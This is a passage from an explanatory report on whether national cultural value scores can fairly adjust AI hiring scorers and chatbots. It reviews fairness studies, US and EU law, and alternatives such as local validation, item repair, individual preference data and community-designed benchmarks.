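
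Individualism scores, however, did not predict people's choices. The table shows how often participants chose the character's preference over the custom:

| Participants' country | Individualism score | What they would do themselves | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 38 | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| India | 48 | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| South Africa | 65 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
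| Britain | 89 | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 91 | 22.9% | 26.8% |

Americans have the highest score, but in their own choices they put personal preference above custom least often. Brazilians have the lowest score and did so most often. The order would be reversed if a high score meant putting personal preference first. This is not a strong test of the scores, because it averaged 40 people per country and included foreign scenes. Still, a developer who used the scores to predict these choices would have ranked Brazil and the United States in the wrong order.

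### Whether ideas of fairness differ by country

If ideas of fairness differ between countries, a developer who wanted to match local values might have to match local ideas of fairness too. Nakao and colleagues looked for such differences using a simple model trained on real loan decisions. The model accepted foreigners at 72% of the rate for citizens. The 388 participants spent 20 minutes exploring 300 of its decisions. They could mark decisions as fair or unfair and suggest how much weight each fact about an applicant should have.

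The researchers then divided participants into high and low groups by their country's score on each Hofstede dimension. People from countries with high uncertainty avoidance marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for people from low-scoring countries. People from more indulgent countries marked an average of 5.5, compared with 7.4 for people from less indulgent ones. Individualism and power distance made no significant difference to the verdicts.

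These differences are modest. The published statistics imply that if one person were picked at random from a country with high uncertainty avoidance and another from a low-scoring country, the first would call a larger share of decisions unfair about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. 345 of the participants came from Europe, and everyone with the same assigned country had the same six scores. Anything else that distinguishes Portugal from Sweden, such as people's experience of banks, could therefore produce the same result, so the study can't show that people who dislike uncertainty judge loans more harshly.

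Individuals differed more than the groups did. When the researchers combined the weights suggested by each group's members, the combined weights from all twelve groups made the model fairer to foreigners, raising their relative acceptance rate from 72% to between 79% and 89%. But of the 230 people who suggested changes, half would have raised the rate, to 91% on average, and half would have lowered it, to 63% on average.

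*Questioning Racial and Gender Bias in AI-based Recommendations* (Gupta and colleagues, 2022) measured individuals' values instead. In the study, 387 people in the United States answered a questionnaire on five of Hofstede's dimensions. They also read seven scenarios in which software treated them better than an equally qualified friend of another race or gender, for example by showing the friend lower-paid jobs. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to question the result.

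The 387 participants studied by Gupta and colleagues varied widely in their values, with a standard deviation of 1.12 points for collectivism on a five-point scale. Each extra point of collectivism was associated with a rise of 0.23 in willingness to question racial bias and 0.18 in willingness to question gender bias. For each extra point of uncertainty avoidance, the rises were 0.19 and 0.13 respectively. If Gupta and colleagues had given every participant the American country scores, they could not have found any of these patterns.

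The questionnaire's "masculinity" scale asked participants how much they agreed that men should hold senior positions and that a career matters more for a man. Oddly, people who agreed more with these statements also said they were more likely to question gender bias, perhaps because some participants tended to pick high numbers. Hofstede's country scores for masculinity come from other questions, but matching a system to this scale would mean matching a prejudice against women's careers, so a developer should read the questions behind a value before matching it.

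In both studies, uncertainty avoidance was linked in the same direction to how readily people called a decision unfair, which is some evidence that people's values affect these judgments. Neither study shows that each country has its own idea of fairness, and the American one could not have. The results suggest that an employer shouldn't rely on complaints to find bias, because some people are less likely than others to object to the same treatment.

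### The law in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the interview bonus would probably be illegal. Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" such tests, because of national origin, race, colour, religion or sex. A bonus for applicants from less individualist countries adjusts their scores, and a lower pass mark for them is a different cutoff. The section has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate.

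Congress added the rule to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the 2011 edition of the *U.S. Code* has the same wording. *The Civil Rights Act of 1991*, a 1992 law-journal article, describes the rule as a ban on "race norming", or grading people against others of their own race.

Section 106 does not define an employment test, so a court might have to decide whether an automated interview score counts as one. An employer might also argue that an applicant's country of residence is not her national origin. For jobs outside the United States, the 1991 Act extends Title VII only to American citizens, so the rule probably doesn't cover a Japanese applicant for a job in Tokyo.

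Doing nothing may also be illegal. Under section 105, an employer may not use a practice that puts people of one national origin at a disadvantage unless it is related to the job and necessary for the business. An employer whose scorer rejects too many modest applicants may have to act, but can't do so by giving extra points to people from certain countries. Giving every applicant less credit for self-promotion would avoid that problem, and in the earlier calculation even a small reduction removed as much error as a perfect bonus.

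The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to build and test high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment and for judging whether people can repay loans. Under Article 10(4), in the European Commission's text of *Article 10*, the data must take account of where and in what setting a system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. Recital 122, as published by Mishcon de Reya, says authorities should presume that a system trained and tested on data from its intended setting meets this requirement. Developers must also look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent them.

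Under Article 10, the developer of an American interview scorer would need data suited to Portugal before selling it there. The article doesn't require the scores to match Portuguese values, and adding a bonus based on a table of national value scores wouldn't change the data. The relevant setting can also be narrower than a country, such as one region or one kind of workplace.

These duties do not apply yet. A law amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the duties for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers recruitment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

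The AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce it from 2 August 2025. About a year after it took effect, authorities had announced no enforcement. Recital 18 defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so a scorer that inferred nervousness from an applicant's face would probably be illegal, while one that used only a transcript probably would not.

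Recital 44, on the European Commission's site, gives two main reasons for the ban. Employers and schools have power over the people they assess, and the science is doubtful because expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". Caso's *In the name of security (against science)* (2025) objects that such serious doubts led only to a narrow ban. The imbalance of power explains why the ban covers work and education, but the scientific doubts apply just as much elsewhere. They also limit what national averages could correct, because even a perfect table of how people in each country show nervousness would not help with an applicant whose signs of nervousness change from day to day.

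## Corrections that do not rest on national scores

The AI Act calls for developers to use data that suit the setting where people will use a system, and such data can replace the table of country scores. An employer who has tested the interview scorer on applicants in Lisbon doesn't need to guess its errors from Portugal's individualism score. The alternatives to national scores take more work than looking up a country's score, and most address only one kind of fault.

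### Local validation

Local validation means comparing a system's results with a better measure of merit, using people from the place where it will operate. For the interview scorer, the employer would take these steps:

1. Choose the outcome, such as a trial task, and decide what counts as a pass before looking at any scores.
2. Give the task to a random sample of applicants, including people the scorer rejected.
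3. Ask applicants about their first language, region, parents' occupation and migration background, and let them decline to answer.
4. Find the share of capable applicants that the scorer rejected in each group, and the share of unsuitable ones that it accepted.
5. If a gap is large enough to matter, change the scorer and test it again on new applicants.

If no trial task is possible, several local experts can rate the applicants without seeing the scores. Their ratings then determine what counts as an error by the scorer, so the employer has to choose the experts carefully.

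Most of the cost is in the second step. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, explain how many people an audit needs to have a good chance of finding unfairness that exists. Suppose the scorer wrongly rejects 20% of capable applicants in one group and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the employer needs about

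(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² = 290

capable applicants in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If half of all applicants pass the trial task, 580 people in each group have to attempt it. At half an hour each, that comes to 580 hours for the two groups. Detecting a five-point difference, 20% against 25%, would take nearly four times as many people.

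A large group can only partly make up for a small one. If the second group has 200 capable applicants, the employer needs about 710 from the first. If the second group has fewer than 165, no number from the first is enough.

Real subgroups are often too small for audits to detect gaps reliably. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' risks, sorted patients in 18 ways and got 78 groups. The median group had 308 people, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. None came close to the roughly 8,000 people needed to detect a five-point gap reliably. That number is high partly because the measure counts only patients who turn out to have the condition.

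*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adds that a very small group may never provide conclusive evidence, however large the gap. For example, if a scorer rejects 40% of all applicants, it will reject all three members of a group of three 6.4% of the time by chance. Testing many groups creates the opposite problem, false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real gaps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, which is a good reason to retest on new applicants before changing anything.

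Governments can share some of the cost by building tests for many developers to use. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology did this in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), which covers general knowledge in sixteen Indian languages, social bias, Indian culture and safety. All five models in its first trial refused every harmful request in the multilingual safety test, but their scores for safety in public digital services ranged from 20% to 100%. Such tests can rule out a poor model, but an employer would still need trial tasks to find out whether a model makes the right hiring decisions.

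### Repairing single questions

Validation can show that a scorer underrates people from country B without showing why. Exam designers look for the cause by checking each question for *differential item functioning*, which means that people of equal ability from different groups perform differently on it. *FairTree* (2026) gives the example of a question that is harder for women than for equally able men.

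Suppose the interview scorer awards a point for each of several things an applicant might do. The employer groups applicants into bands by their trial-task results and compares the two countries within each band. This table uses invented figures to show the share of applicants who earn the point on each of two items, with 100 applicants from each country in each band.

| Trial-task result | Names a personal achievement: A | Names a personal achievement: B | Explains how to trace a missing payment: A | Explains how to trace a missing payment: B |
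|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Middle | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The achievement item favours A in every band. In the lowest band, the odds of earning the point are 50 to 50 in A and 30 to 70 in B, so A's odds are 2.3 times as high. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a standard weighted average over the three bands, is also 2.3. For the payment item it is 1, so equally able people in A and B do equally well.

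Sorting by ability is essential. If most of A's applicants were in the high band and most of B's in the low one, A would do much better on the payment item overall, even if nothing were wrong with the item.

For an accountant's job, the employer could drop the achievement item or rewrite it as "What did your team achieve, and what was your part in it?" With the new wording, the employer asks a modest applicant directly for facts she would otherwise leave out. No bonus can recover those facts. The new wording also helps modest people from A, as does a smaller reward for style.

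Dropping items makes a score less reliable. If five equally good items have a combined reliability of 0.75, four of them have about 0.71. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) proposes keeping the items and using records of what people did while answering to change how they count. The method uses group labels to choose the weights, but then scores each person only on their own behaviour.

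Interview ratings need a finer test because graders usually give a mark on a scale instead of a single point. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Differential Step Functioning*, Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs (2009) explain that traditional methods give one figure for the whole item and don't show which marks cause the problem, and they describe a way to check each step of the scale. For example, graders might treat both countries alike up to a 4 but reserve the 5 for people who praise themselves.

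The approach also works on the individual features that an automated scorer measures. Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017) applied it to an essay-marking program in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*. An employer could test the features of an interview scorer, such as hedging words or answer length, in the same way. A language model that gives one score for a whole transcript has no separate items to test, so the employer would first have to make it score each answer separately.

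Exam designers often sort people by their total score instead of a separate task. Sorting by total score misses a bias that every item shares, as do tests of measurement invariance. The employer also has to identify the right groups to compare, though *FairTree* adapts a method that searches for them by splitting people on several characteristics in turn.

### Asking people directly

A chatbot's bias may come from whose preferences it learned. Developers can ask people in many countries which replies they prefer and keep each person's answers separate, instead of inferring preferences from a national average.

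PRISM was an early large attempt. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The participants described their values, talked with some of 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. They earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, roughly £16,000 in total. All the participants used English, and the sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

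The project compared existing models, rather than training new ones, and found that their ranking depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places when only participants from Africa were counted, and another fell seven places when only those from Asia were. Some of this was noise, since random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Even in the American sample, which was meant to match the census, participants ranked the most popular model first only 45% of the time when comparing it with up to three others. Choosing the most popular model for each country would therefore still leave many people with one they liked less.

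Researchers have since trained on these ratings. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models trained on PRISM and a second dataset, covering seven countries in all. The models predicted minority preferences up to 7 points better than the baseline, but developers would still have to use those predictions to train a chatbot.

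#### Giving people a real choice

People can only choose among the replies that a model offers them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel advice, people chose between replies that expressed different values. Their preferences varied widely within every country along both axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

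Asking a model for a reply several times adds little variety. If each reply has a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, a set of four will include at least one such reply 1 − 0.96⁴ = 15% of the time, which matches the average that Zhang and colleagues measured. In the other 85% of sets, a religious rater has no traditional reply to choose. The researchers instead asked one model for four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

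They then trained Llama models towards each end of both axes. Models trained on ordinary sets of replies beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, while those trained on the varied sets won about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that models can learn a wider range of values from varied replies. It does not show that users liked the outcome, because GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies and judged the results.

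The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, far more than for PRISM. Half of the participants made at least 67 comparisons, enough to learn something about their individual tastes. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so developers can also see where people disagree.

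Direct preferences don't always beat survey data. Agarwal and colleagues compared a model trained on Community Alignment with one trained on dilemmas they had built from individual survey answers. Evaluators in India picked the survey-trained model's replies as more typical of their country 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, about chance. The question favoured the survey data because it asked which reply was more typical of the country, not which one the evaluators liked.

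Ratings also reflect more than the rater's values. Kirk and colleagues found that longer replies got higher scores and refusals got lower ones, whatever the subject. A developer who treats every preference as a statement of values will misread a liking for longer replies as a cultural difference.

### Representing disagreement

Averaging people's preferences would hide disagreement within a country, as national scores do. Suppose everyone in country A answers 3 on a five-point question, while half of country B answers 1 and the other half answers 5. Both countries average 3, but a system that answers 3 matches everyone in A and nobody in B. *Distributional alignment* instead means matching the whole spread of a population's answers.

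*Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, weights each respondent so that the sample resembles the population. If young people are 40% of a population but only 20% of the respondents, for instance, each young person's answer counts twice and everyone else's counts 0.75 times. One of the paper's measures is the Hellinger distance,

√(1 − Σ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who choose option *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of the model's answers that do. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 70% of people say yes, a model that always says yes is 0.40 away, and one that says yes 65% of the time is only 0.04 away. A test that checked only the most common answer would rate the two models equally.

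Recent results are mixed. Borah and colleagues found that models often chose the same option as the majority of people in scenes about local customs, but were poor at identifying the scenes people disagreed about. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was 0.24.

Models may contain more information about disagreement than their answers show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that a model's own answers bunch on one or two options, while its estimates of how a population would answer are closer to the real spread. A developer who wants to know how divided Indonesians are on a question should therefore ask the model what percentage would choose each option, instead of asking it the question many times.

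Training can improve these estimates. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trained models on groups' answers and on the differences between groups. The method beat earlier ones on five surveys and needed up to 69% less real data. This is good evidence that the method improves survey predictions, but not that it leads to better advice. Models still have difficulty with smaller groups. *CommunityBench* (2026) tested 17 models on 6,919 communities and found that the models had only a limited ability to represent each community's norms and preferences.

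A chatbot can match a population's views perfectly and still serve individuals badly. Suppose 70% of users hold one view and 30% another. A chatbot that gives each view at random in those proportions agrees with 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of users, fewer than the 70% it would agree with if it always gave the majority's view. Dierking and colleagues' proposed training target also has this weakness, because it sets the mix of views across many requests but not who receives which view. The distribution is more useful if the chatbot describes both views or asks the user for her own.

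A hiring system has to give each applicant one result, but it can still use disagreement among graders. If local graders split three to two over an interview, the employer can send similar cases to a second panel instead of training the scorer to treat the two minority grades as errors.

### Tests designed with local communities

A developer can measure disagreement perfectly and still ask the wrong questions. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls for "intentionally cultural evaluation", which examines the cultural assumptions in every test, not only in tests about culture. Evaluators would consider what a test measures, how it scores answers and the circumstances in which people use the system, and local communities would help design the test.

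Korean emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. A test of email writing may not cover such emails, or its scoring may mark the opening as padding. Circumstances also matter because Korean has different levels of politeness, so an assistant's informal "Good question!" can be grammatical but awkward. Oh and colleagues' position paper argues for tests that account for such differences, but it includes no experiments showing that these tests lead to better systems.

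A project in India offers some practical evidence. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, designed a test of health chatbots in three stages:

1. They interviewed five health organisations that work with local communities about what people ask and what makes a good answer.
2. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam wrote 810 health questions and adapted another 780 from English.
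3. Twenty-three native speakers rated three models' answers to the 810 new questions and chose the better answer in each pair.

The researchers used the interviews to write sample questions that no table of values would suggest. One was whether a person with low blood pressure can fast for a Hindu festival. Another was how a patient could change gynaecologists without awkwardness when the current one tells the patient's mother everything.

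The workers earned 10 rupees for each question, so writing all 1,590 cost 15,900 rupees, or less than $200. That figure excludes training, staff time and the ratings, and the five organisations volunteered their time.

Using language models as judges would save more money, but in this study it would have changed the result. Two AI judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other and only 0.13 with people's. The AI judges gave nearly every answer top marks, so their ratings had little variation to correlate with anything. But the direct comparisons also showed a disagreement, as people preferred the Chinese model Qwen3 overall and GPT-4o preferred the Indian model Sarvam-M.

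The local raters also had limits. The fifteen question writers were 19 to 36 years old, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly, so the questions may not reflect the needs of older or less educated people. Raters judged accuracy by general knowledge, which is risky in medicine. One question asked whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever, and an answer that confidently repeated a popular belief might have scored well. Local people can judge whether medical advice is clear and practical, but doctors should check its accuracy.

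### Comparing the methods with national scores

| Method | Main cost | Small countries and groups | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| National score | Almost nothing | Covers any country in the table, but no groups within it | Same adjustment for everyone from a country |
| Local validation | Hundreds of trial tasks per group | Possible anywhere, but finds only large gaps in small groups | None until the employer changes the scorer |
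| Item repair | A separate measure of ability | A repair found in a large group can help small ones | Same rules for everyone |
| Individual preferences | Paid raters | Few countries so far | Can adapt to each user's choices |
| Distribution of answers | Survey records for individuals | Small groups need larger samples | Keeps minority views, but not who holds them |
| Community-designed tests | Local organisers and paid workers | Well suited to small communities | Finds needs that outsiders miss |

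For hiring, item repair with local validation is the strongest option because it removes the unfair reward itself and then checks the result. For chatbots, individual preferences are more useful because a user can correct the system's first guess.

National surveys have wider coverage. The survey data that Agarwal and colleagues used cover 92 countries and territories, compared with five for Community Alignment. The researchers also could not find enough evaluators in Malaysia or Zimbabwe on Prolific. A developer releasing a chatbot in Zimbabwe may have survey answers but no local ratings. In that case, a national score is the best available information for choosing what to test first or setting a provisional default. Individual answers, if available, are better than the average because they also show how much people disagree.

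The national score should count for less as local evidence arrives. Suppose a developer wants to know a community's average on some value and has surveyed *n* of its members at random. If communities' averages typically differ from the national one by *τ* and people within a community differ by *σ*, the best estimate gives the local sample a weight of

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

and the national score the rest. With *τ* = 5 and *σ* = 15, the local sample gets 36% of the weight with 5 people, 69% with 20 and 92% with 100. Twenty people are thus already worth more than the national score, provided that they are a fair sample of the community. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people in each of four Asian cultures, enough to see some of the differences within each one as well.
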